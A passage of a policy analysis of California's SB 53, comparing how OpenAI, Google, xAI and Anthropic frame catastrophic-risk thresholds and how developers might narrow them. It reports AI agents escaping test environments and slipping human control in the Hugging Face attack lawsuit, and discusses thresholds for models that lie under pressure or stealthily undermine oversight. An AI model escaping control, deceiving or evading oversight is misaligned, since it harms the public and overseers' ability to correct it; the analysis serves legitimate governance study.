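On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework has tiers for model capabilities and covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic also kept its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as voluntary and had revised five times by April 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frontier AI frameworks, so it probably doesn't require Anthropic to keep promises made only in the voluntary policy.

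OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The company acknowledges in the new framework that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

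OpenAI adapts the statutory phrase in its definition for SB 53, which includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", such as the risk that a model will materially contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage. The statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's casualty figure would not apply to the earlier hospital scenario, in which a model seriously injures 60 patients but nobody dies. This looks like loose drafting rather than an attempt to narrow the law, because the company gives the figure only as an example and states elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as the act defines them. Still, a safety team that worked from OpenAI's wording alone would use the wrong threshold.

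xAI (now SpaceXAI) stayed closest to the statute at first. In the framework it published on the eve of the law's taking effect, xAI (2025) quoted the whole definition in a footnote. It then used a phrase of its own, promising stronger safeguards for user prompts that pose "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Putting "non-trivial" where the statute has "material" resembles the triviality reading, which sets a low bar. But xAI did not offer the phrase as an interpretation of the act, and it applied the phrase to single prompts, whereas the statute is about the risk from a developer's work with a model.

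xAI (2026) dropped both the quotation and the phrase when it revised its framework six months later. In the revised version, the company mostly uses the EU code's vocabulary and looks for ways a model could fail that present "significant or unmitigated risk".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not repeat SB 53's definition, but it uses both "foreseeable" and "material". Google sets its main thresholds by identifying the "main foreseeable paths" through which a model could cause severe harm. One of its lower thresholds refers to a "material risk" of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Since this risk is material even though the harm is not severe, Google seems to use "material" to describe how likely the harm is, and other words to describe how bad it would be. The framework gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", so a reader cannot tell whether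 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage would count as severe.

### Choosing which risks to track

A company has to choose which dangers to measure before it can set a threshold for any of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and it concentrates on three areas that the company calls Tracked Categories. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Read in their ordinary senses, these requirements fit the statute unevenly:

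| Requirement | A statutory risk it would admit | A statutory risk it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A biological attack aided by a model that can correct a specialist's mistakes | An accident of a familiar general kind whose exact causes nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | An autonomous cyberattack, which testers can rehearse on a simulated network | A rare escape from control that no test would reliably provoke |
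| Severe | An epidemic that kills a million people | Sixty serious injuries, if the company reserves the word for larger disasters |
| Net new | An unsupervised attack on thousands of networks at a speed no human group could match | A chemical attack that the attacker could have managed alone, but in which the model gave expert-level help |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The release of a contagious virus | A fraud in which an escaped agent slowly steals $1.2 billion that banks could later recover |

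Of these terms, "plausible" is closest to "foreseeable", since both exclude risks that are merely conceivable. But a company might call a risk plausible only once it can describe each step leading to the harm. That would be a stricter test than the one in *Bigbee*, where the court required only that the general character of the accident be foreseeable.

"Net new" goes further than anything in the act. SB 53 excludes information available from sources other than foundation models, but it does not exclude every outcome that people could have produced without AI. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable also has no counterpart in the act. A loss of more than $1 billion from a single incident can count under SB 53 however slowly it builds up.

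The five requirements identify kinds of harm and leave probability to be assessed later, so none of them tests whether a risk is "material". An attack with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening could meet all five, while a fairly likely disaster could fail one.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework avoids most of the mismatch by starting from the statutory language. Its category for loss of control also copies part of the act's list of conduct, and includes autonomous acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them. Google and xAI have no separate category for such crimes, so they would have to assess them under misalignment or loss of control. All three companies' current frameworks also cover manipulation of the public, which appears in the EU code but not among SB 53's three kinds of conduct.

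Google's way of choosing thresholds has a different weakness. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow them. Other foreseeable paths may get no threshold, although several minor ones can add up to a material risk. This matters because Google deems the risk acceptable for any model that reaches none of its thresholds. The company says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk, which should catch some of what it missed.

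### From a risk to a threshold

Not every company had thresholds when SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it examined, and conditions for halting development in eight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the companies also define their tiers differently and leave different margins between a worrying test result and the threshold.

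| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google, April 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats SB 53's definition? | Adapts it, with deaths but not injuries | No | Yes, in full | No |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation |
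| Thresholds | Three tiers each for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | Capability levels tied to "severe" or "significant" harm | Limits on test scores | No specific levels |
| Probability of a catastrophe | No figure, though OpenAI says it estimates probability | No figure | No figure | No figure, though xAI says it estimates probability |

For weapons, OpenAI places a model in Tier 1 if it offers little more than public sources or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without a human if connected to the right equipment.

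OpenAI's tiers don't clearly cover a model that could save a trained virologist months of work on a known pathogen. This is more than minor help to an expert, but it involves neither a novice nor a new threat. OpenAI could reasonably put such a model in Tier 2, since a model that useful to a virologist could probably teach a beginner too, but the wording doesn't require it. SB 53 covers expert-level help to anybody. It also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, for which OpenAI's upper tiers contain no specific test. The company explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

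OpenAI compares the help a Tier 2 model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, before the public had chatbots of this kind. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Both baselines are consistent with SB 53's exclusion for public information.

Google relaxes this comparison when it decides whether to release a model. It may then regard the additional risk of its own release as probably low if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. That argument might justify a release, but it would not take the risk outside SB 53's definition if the danger comes from information available only from AI models.

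Google's cyber threshold also differs in type from OpenAI's. Google's applies when a model's help with high-impact attacks would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's upper tiers apply when the model can perform certain attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. In principle, Google's threshold is closer to the expected-harm reading of "material" because it depends on how much harm would follow and not just on what the model can do, but nobody outside Google can apply it without a figure for "severe".

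Google has a lower threshold for weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm, but no equivalent for cyberattacks. Because it puts no figure on severe harm, it could class a $1.5 billion cyberattack as significant rather than severe. No cyber threshold would then apply to a model that could carry out such an attack, even though the damage exceeds SB 53's limit.

The companies are least sure about loss of control. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for this risk "exploratory". Google applies extra checks once a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This test is sensible for a danger with thin evidence, because doubt leads to more scrutiny, but it leaves open how small a remaining chance Google would ignore.

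### Limits on test scores

Only xAI published numerical limits. In December 2025, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test of biology and chemistry. Its second limit, for loss of control, was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

Neither number is the probability of a catastrophe. A model that answered 499 of 10,000 restricted questions would pass, and so would one that lied in 49 percent of the MASK tests. The score for restricted questions is still useful evidence of residual risk, because it measures how the model behaves with its safeguards on.

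The limits also gave outsiders something to check, but by June 2026 xAI had removed them, along with the names of its tests. The new framework refers to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but doesn't define any tiers. That sentence matches one in the framework OpenAI had published a month earlier, which does define them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds, but readers can learn very little about xAI's thresholds from a reference to unspecified tiers.

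### Acceptable is not the opposite of material

OpenAI says it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. This resembles the balancing test in *Basic*, the merger case. OpenAI does not publish the estimates, so readers cannot compare its judgment with anyone else's.

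OpenAI, Google and xAI each use their estimates to judge whether a risk is *acceptable*, whereas SB 53's definition covers risks that are *material*. Suppose Tamarack, the invented AI company, estimates a 2 percent yearly chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 60 people. Its managers might accept that risk because they expect the model to save thousands of lives through medical research. The risk would still matter to the public, and it passes both numerical tests discussed earlier. If Tamarack reported only that the risk was acceptable, readers would not learn that it was also catastrophic under the statute.

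Google may accept weaker protection for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks, and it describes its whole approach as "balancing safety with innovation". The benefits of open release and innovation are legitimate considerations in deciding whether to release a model, but they do not make an attack less likely.

The frameworks also give less attention to models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI applies its process to internal models "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. Google requires an assessment of misuse safeguards only before it releases a model outside the company, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. The statute's definition does not distinguish between internal and released models. Tamarack could have an unreleased model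 that would pose a material risk if one employee misused it, and under a framework like Google's, the company might never formally estimate that risk.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In September 2026 OpenAI decided to treat its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the framework's two cyber levels. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) A model is also "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only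 a general goal.

Tier 3 in the Frontier Governance Framework, the document OpenAI wrote for SB 53, has the same wording as the Critical level. A model that meets one therefore meets the other, so the decision about Astra is directly relevant to both.

OpenAI would struggle to argue that a serious autonomous cyberattack by such a model is unforeseeable, since its own framework describes such an attack. The framework's wording also fits the definition's cyberattack item fairly well, because a model that needs no human intervention can attack without "meaningful human oversight".

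A model's tier does not determine whether its risk is material, because the tier measures what the model can do and not how likely a disaster is once safeguards are in place. In the earlier example, safeguards made the risk from Tamarack's network-attacking model immaterial under both numerical tests, but they would not change the model's tier. OpenAI could therefore, without contradiction, call a model Critical and maintain that the released version poses no catastrophic risk.

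The label can also reflect doubt. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. A company that does this could argue, with some justification, that a precautionary label proves nothing about the actual risk, but doubt about a very large harm can make a risk material by itself, as in the earlier example of Tamarack's biologists.

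A model below Tier 3 could still pose a catastrophic risk. A Tier 2 model can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected companies. If it found a flaw in software that thousands of them share, one incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage even if the model never compromised a critical system. OpenAI uses the tiers to decide when to strengthen its safeguards, and SB 53 does not make Tier 3 the point at which a risk becomes catastrophic.

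A transparency report could clear this up by giving the tier, the estimated chance of a statutory incident with safeguards in place, and the developer's view on whether that chance is material. SB 53 does not clearly require developers to say whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, so a developer may be able to comply by reporting only the tier.

### Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons

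Anthropic concluded in 2026 that models had reached its CB-1 level, which concerns non-novel chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The same distinction separates OpenAI's Tier 2 from its Tier 3. It makes sense for planning safeguards, because defenders may have vaccines, detectors or treatments for a known agent but not for a new one.

SB 53 does not distinguish between novel and existing weapons. Smallpox and nerve agents are not novel, and either could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The finding about CB-1 therefore matters more under the statutory definition, and the reassuring finding about CB-2 does not settle whether a model poses a catastrophic risk.

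A known agent can pose a greater risk than a new one that might kill far more people. Suppose Tamarack estimates that, each year, its model has a 2 percent chance of helping somebody use a known agent, with 200 casualties, and a 1 in a million chance of helping create a new one that kills 500,000. The expected toll is 4 casualties a year from the known agent and 0.5 from the new one, which fails both of the numerical tests that the known agent passes.

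CB-1, like OpenAI's tiers, is defined by what a model can do. A model that could help with a known weapon might pose little residual risk behind good filters, so reaching CB-1 does not prove a catastrophic risk. It does make the risk foreseeable, and a developer claiming that the model poses no catastrophic risk would therefore have to argue that the risk is not "material".

Anthropic's voluntary policy contained no threshold for cyberattacks after February 2026. An earlier version had described the danger but put off choosing a threshold, and Anterola and colleagues found that the next major version dropped the category without setting one. Yet cyberattacks are among the risks that Anthropic lists for its compliance framework. That framework is therefore the document to consult for what the company has promised California, even though the voluntary policy is better known.

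### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), which scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

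The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve. It was 54 percent overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding possible risks) | 16% | 47% |
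| Analysis and evaluation (judging how serious they are) | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is lowest for analysis and evaluation, where a company would have to decide what makes a risk material. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues wanted them to express this as a probability and a severity, but found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. No company therefore had a good numerical test that its competitors could have borrowed for SB 53.

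Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. If a reasonable developer would have searched beyond the usual list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a company that never searched cannot claim that a danger was unforeseeable just because it was not on its list.

The scores have limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and scoring involves judgment. A low score is also not evidence of a violation. SB 53 does not require a company to state how much risk it will tolerate, so a framework could satisfy the act and still score poorly against the standards used for nuclear plants. But vague commitments make the act harder to enforce. The researchers note that it remains legally unclear what would violate a company's own framework,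 and they found many important promises softened by phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Vague wording can also cause trouble for the companies. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law, which OpenAI denies, the company described some of the language in its own Preparedness Framework as ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026).

Several companies have revised or replaced their documents since the study came out, so its scores are a poor guide to their current commitments. Google added its lower capability levels in April 2026, raised its security standard for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and published a glossary. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement overall but found that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.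 OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also postdates the study.

xAI's revision illustrates one of the study's warnings. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and argued that a stated limit at least makes such weakening visible. Anyone can see that xAI dropped its 1-in-20 limit, because it had published the number. If a company quietly changes its idea of an "acceptable" risk, its framework can stay exactly the same.

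## Whether a developer can define a risk away

A developer that decides privately what counts as "acceptable" or "severe" could use the same freedom to keep a danger out of its reports. It might call a risk too unlikely to be material, set a capability threshold so high that its models never reach it, describe a scenario so narrowly that it falls outside the definition, or rely on an exclusion. These choices don't remove the duty to publish a framework or a transparency report, which depends on computing power and revenue. But they can leave those documents with little in them and excuse the developer from some safeguards and incident reports.

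### Four ways to shrink a risk

The word "material" gives a developer the most room, because the act contains no number, period or method for judging probability. Suppose Tamarack, the invented AI company, estimates a 2 percent yearly chance that its model will contribute to an attack with 60 casualties. The estimate depends on four assumptions: how many people would try, what share could get access, what share of those would succeed, and how often a success would hurt that many people. If a manager persuades the team to lower each assumption by a fifth, the chance becomes

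2 percent × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.82 percent

Expected casualties fall from 1.2 a year to about 0.5, so the risk now fails both numerical tests discussed earlier, although no single change looks dishonest.

Developers must summarize even reassuring assessments, which makes defining a risk away somewhat harder, but they don't have to publish their assumptions. An outsider who read only that the risk was immaterial could not tell that the team had lowered four numbers to reach that conclusion.

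A high capability threshold can keep the question of probability from coming up at all. AGORA's copy of the act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which leaves the choice to the company. Suppose Tamarack promises extra safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in 9 of 10 runs. Its new model succeeds in 6 of 10, so Tamarack does not owe the safeguards. Yet if each run is independent, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in three tries is

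1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94 percent

The Attorney General could answer that the thresholds must identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and that a model this capable plainly could pose one. But the act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" defining its thresholds, and a developer with a badly chosen threshold has still described its approach. A court would have to decide whether the duty to describe the approach also requires the developer to choose sensible thresholds.

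Tamarack's threshold does not change the statutory definition, though. If somebody used the model in an attack that injured 60 people, the risk might still have been foreseeable and material. In that case, Tamarack would owe an incident report even though the model never reached the 9 in 10 threshold.

Describing a scenario narrowly rarely helps a developer argue that a risk is unforeseeable, because California courts usually look at the general character of an event. It may help more in arguing over what counts as "a single incident". Suppose an escaped agent spends a month interfering with equipment at 12 hospitals and seriously injures eight patients at each. That makes 96 casualties, but only eight per incident if Tamarack treats each hospital separately, which is far below 50. The bill's July 2025 wording, "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", would have covered the whole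 month. One agent acting after one escape still looks like a single incident, but Tamarack could argue otherwise under the final wording.

A developer could also assume that a criminal supervises the model in every cyberattack scenario, so that the definition's item on unsupervised conduct would not apply. But that item covers conduct without "meaningful" human oversight, which limits how far this assumption can exclude attacks. For example, a person who approves a thousand commands an hour without reading them does not provide meaningful oversight.

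A developer would find it fairly hard to stretch the exclusion for public information, because showing that part of the model's help is available elsewhere would not be enough. If textbooks explain 45 steps of a procedure and the model explains the five where beginners usually fail, the exclusion should not cover the risk from the model's help with those five.

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" has less certain limits. Suppose a federal agency lawfully uses Tamarack's model and the model escapes from the agency's network. Tamarack could argue that this danger comes from lawful government activity. The better reading seems to be that the exclusion covers the agency's use but not the model's escape, though the act contains no test for separating the two.

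### What the Legislature cut

Earlier drafts would have required developers to disclose some of these choices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced the 8 July text in its July analysis, along with amendments Wiener had agreed to. The 5 September version lacked most of the relevant disclosure requirements, and the Legislature did not restore them before enactment.

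| Disclosure | 8 July 2025 | July committee amendments | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models left out of the safety protocol | Explain how the developer excludes models that "do not pose material catastrophic risks" | Explain how it excludes models "incapable of" posing such risks, and state which models the protocol includes | Removed |
| Reasons for releasing a model | Required if the release would pose a catastrophic risk | Required for every release | Removed |
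| Why the evidence supports the conclusions | Not required | Required | Removed |
| First crossing of a threshold | No report | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | Removed |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | Removed |
| Outside evaluators | State their access, their independence and any constraints on them | The same | State only the extent of their involvement |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Publish them | Publish them | Send confidential summaries to OES |

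The change from "do not pose" to "incapable of" posing made the wording stricter. A model with good filters may pose no material risk but still be capable of posing one if somebody removes the filters. Under the July amendments, a developer could not have relied on its safeguards to leave such a model out of its protocol.

Losing that item weakened the law less than one might expect. The July bill covered a large developer's foundation models of every size, so companies needed a way to exclude small ones. The enacted framework duty applies to a developer's frontier models, which the law defines by computing power. Tamarack therefore cannot leave a frontier model out of its framework merely by judging it safe.

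The loss of the release explanation matters more. Under the 8 July text, a developer had to justify a release only if it would pose a catastrophic risk, so a company could avoid having to do so by finding no such risk. The committee's amendment removed that incentive by requiring reasons for every release. The September text dropped the requirement. Large developers must still describe in their frameworks how they review assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but they do not have to explain any particular decision.

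A report when a threshold was first crossed would have warned the state before anyone was hurt, without an argument over whether the risk was material. But it would have depended on thresholds that developers chose themselves, and given them another reason to choose high ones.

Under the July amendments, auditors would have reported whether a developer had substantially complied with its protocol and where the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. Reporting unclear passages would have directly addressed vague definitions. The committee argued for audits by comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and it delayed them until 2030 so that the market for AI auditors could grow.

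The reasons for the cuts are only partly on record. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the end of the audits and of public reports on internal use among the September changes meant to address opposition concerns. It did not specifically discuss the removal of the release explanations or threshold reports. Two other items on its list, "simplifying disclosure requirements" and limiting some incident categories to events that actually cause harm, probably account for those removals. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, a newsletter issue from shortly before the final votes, reported that the audits had disappeared "only last week".

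The Legislature also softened its findings. The July version referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the enacted version refers to a "concern". The Legislature also removed a July finding about "a significant information asymmetry" between people with access to a company's data and everyone else. A developer could cite the first change to argue that lawmakers were unsure how serious the risks were, though a concern is still a good reason to require disclosure.

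One change made the bill stronger. The July text required large developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols, and the September text also required them to "comply with" those protocols.

### Complaints about OpenAI's promises

A court can enforce a company's duty to follow its framework without deciding what "material" means, because the Attorney General needs to prove only that the company made a promise and broke it.

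In early 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this duty with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputes the complaint and says its Preparedness Framework is ambiguous, which is a convenient defense because OpenAI wrote the framework. The deleted audit provision would have required an auditor to point out that ambiguity.

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a broader accusation, alleging at least three violations by OpenAI that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, adopted in May, provides for rating each new model from tier one to three in each of four risk categories. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

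OpenAI replied that it complies with California law and publishes its results in its system cards and safety frameworks. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the newer framework explains how its existing practices line up with regulatory requirements.

That reply is fairly persuasive for cyberattacks, because Astra's "Critical" rating matches Tier 3 in the newer framework and a reader can convert one into the other. The reply is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of that risk to convert.

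The act also strengthens the complaint. If the tiers are the results of assessments under the framework, OpenAI had to summarize them in its transparency reports. If it never assigned the tiers, it may have failed to follow the framework. OpenAI might still argue that the framework allows an equivalent assessment under another name, and a court would have to read the two documents together to decide.

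The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $3 million if the court counted one violation for each of the three models, and $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers separately for each model.

Nobody appears to have announced a penalty or a lawsuit under SB 53 over either complaint. Both complaints concern whether OpenAI kept its promises, and neither depends on what makes a risk foreseeable or material. A watchdog can check a promise against a published document, but it would need OpenAI's private estimates to show that the company had wrongly dismissed a risk as immaterial.

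### Honest mistakes and false statements

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to a developer's conclusions about risk. The September amendments added an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

Suppose Tamarack announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, although its safety team has estimated a 2 percent yearly chance of an attack with 60 casualties. The company says it treats a risk as material only if the chance is at least 5 percent. It can argue that its statement was true because, under that test, a 2 percent risk is not material. If the court rejects the test, Tamarack can still argue that it adopted the test honestly and that the test was reasonable, since no court or agency had defined "material."

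An email showing that managers chose 5 percent after they saw the 2 percent estimate would badly damage the claim of good faith. The 5 percent test also looks unreasonable for very large disasters, because it would treat a 4 percent chance of a million deaths as immaterial. But a judge might hesitate to call a company's reading of "material" unreasonable when the Legislature left the word undefined.

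The exception gives much less protection to statements of fact. If Tamarack had written that its own team put the chance below 0.1 percent, the statement would be false, because the team's estimate was 2 percent, and Tamarack could hardly call the error reasonable. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer to publish a broad conclusion without the number behind it, even though outsiders need that number.

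There is still a good argument for the exception. Risk assessments are partly forecasts, and honest forecasters are sometimes wrong. If every mistaken estimate exposed a company to a penalty, developers would publish as little as the law allowed. The Legislature could have protected honest forecasts with less risk of abuse by requiring a developer to publish its estimate and its reading of "material" before using the exception.

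### Redactions and outside evaluators

A developer can also redact its reasoning to protect trade secrets or security. In September the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups objected that the redaction rules required too much of developers. They wanted the law to exempt such information from disclosure, which would have spared developers from justifying each redaction.

In the same letter, the trade groups quoted a distinction drawn by Newsom's working group. Companies can generally publish the broad risks of their models without weakening security, but they should be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities. On that view, Tamarack could properly redact a set of prompts that defeats its filters. It would have a hard time justifying the redaction of the probability at which it considers a risk material, because that number would not help anyone attack the model,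 and commercial embarrassment is not a permitted ground for redaction.

The act does not require Tamarack to send the unredacted version to anyone. Readers see only a description of what is missing and why, so the Attorney General would probably have to investigate or sue to check whether the stated reasons are valid.

Outside evaluators could check a developer's reasoning before release, but the act does not require developers to use them. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and report the extent of their involvement, which may be none. It does not have to disclose whether the evaluators were independent or how long they had access to the model.

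Evaluators who disagree with the developer may also find it risky to say so. The Assembly committee noted in September that removing contractors from the whistleblower rules left outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected. The July version of the bill would have barred a developer from using contracts to stop its risk-assessment suppliers from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities.

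### Who would notice

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would have to start with press reports, whistleblower tips, or the Attorney General's suspicions. Transformer similarly predicted that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider.

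The Midas Project's complaints suggest that this prediction was somewhat too pessimistic, because the group noticed missing tiers by comparing public documents, without needing a leak. But this method only catches omissions that are visible in the documents. It would not reveal four lowered assumptions behind a plausible summary in Tamarack's report.

California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack includes public nuisance and unfair competition claims. These claims do not require more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a company cannot escape them by arguing that a danger falls outside SB 53's definition. Bonta's complaint called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleged, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,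 alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot".

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to weigh the potential harm from unsafe testing against the testing's social value. That resembles SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" test more than SB 53's requirement that a risk be "material". A nuisance claim also lets a judge order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for civil penalties.

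The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of the two defendants were found to have committed 80 violations, one per incident, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, for example by counting each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

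The state says it has struggled to learn what happened, even with the power to issue subpoenas. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and has published technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state's account is right, a member of the public has little hope of working out from a short summary how a company judged a risk.

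Regular audits would reduce this dependence on investigations. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which are relevant to the practical objection that there were too few qualified auditors for the 2030 audits. Even with more auditors, stopping a developer from defining a risk away would require giving them access to the developer's private estimates and the authority to report that a threshold or definition was too vague to apply. The deleted provision would have provided both, since it gave auditors access to the materials they reasonably needed.

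The Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the problem, because it leaves out the definition of "catastrophic risk". For the three definitions it does cover, the department must consider whether people outside a company could verify that they apply, which would also be well worth asking about "material". Newsom's September request for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents doesn't solve the problem either, because adding a kind of incident would not settle how likely the incident has to be.

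Federal rules could avoid this problem for incident reports. OES may designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer may then choose to follow it instead. If that standard required reports of every escape from a test environment, a developer that chose it would have to report an escape without first judging whether the risk was material. This option does not cover frameworks or transparency reports.

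### Whether self-definition defeats the purpose

Critics can cite the Legislature's findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". If Tamarack treats a 1 percent risk as material and its competitor Larkmoor uses 5 percent, their conclusions are neither standardized nor comparable. Larkmoor could report no catastrophic risk from a model twice as dangerous as Tamarack's. A reader who did not know the companies used different thresholds would think Larkmoor was safer.

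Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and found only "partial or vague alignment". It called the resulting system foundational but limited. The analysis assessed the law's text less than two weeks after the act took effect, so it doesn't show how companies have behaved.

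Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more favorable to the law but warns that reporting could become an administrative formality. Its example is the summary of internal risks, which it says a company must file every quarter even if nothing has changed. This slightly overstates the requirement, because a developer may choose another reasonable schedule. The concern still applies when developers define the law's terms for themselves, since a company that has chosen a convenient meaning of "material" could file the same reassuring summary for years.

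Defenders can reply that the law was never meant to dictate the answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by Newsom's working group, bases its recommendations on "trust but verify". On this view, the state knows too little to set a good probability threshold. If developers must publish how they judge risk, outsiders can compare the methods and criticize the weak ones, and lawmakers can turn the best one into a rule. The working group expected public, verified assessments to produce a "race to the top".

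The argument depends heavily on verification. The working group recommended outside assessment alongside disclosure because developers alone cannot fully understand their technology's risks. SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the audits, so it may not deliver the benefits the group expected from having both.

Anthropic made a more modest case when it supported the bill. It wrote that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. By that argument, a legal duty to keep publishing is useful even if each company chooses its own terms, because no company can gain an advantage by publishing nothing. The argument is weaker when a company keeps publishing but makes its promises vaguer.

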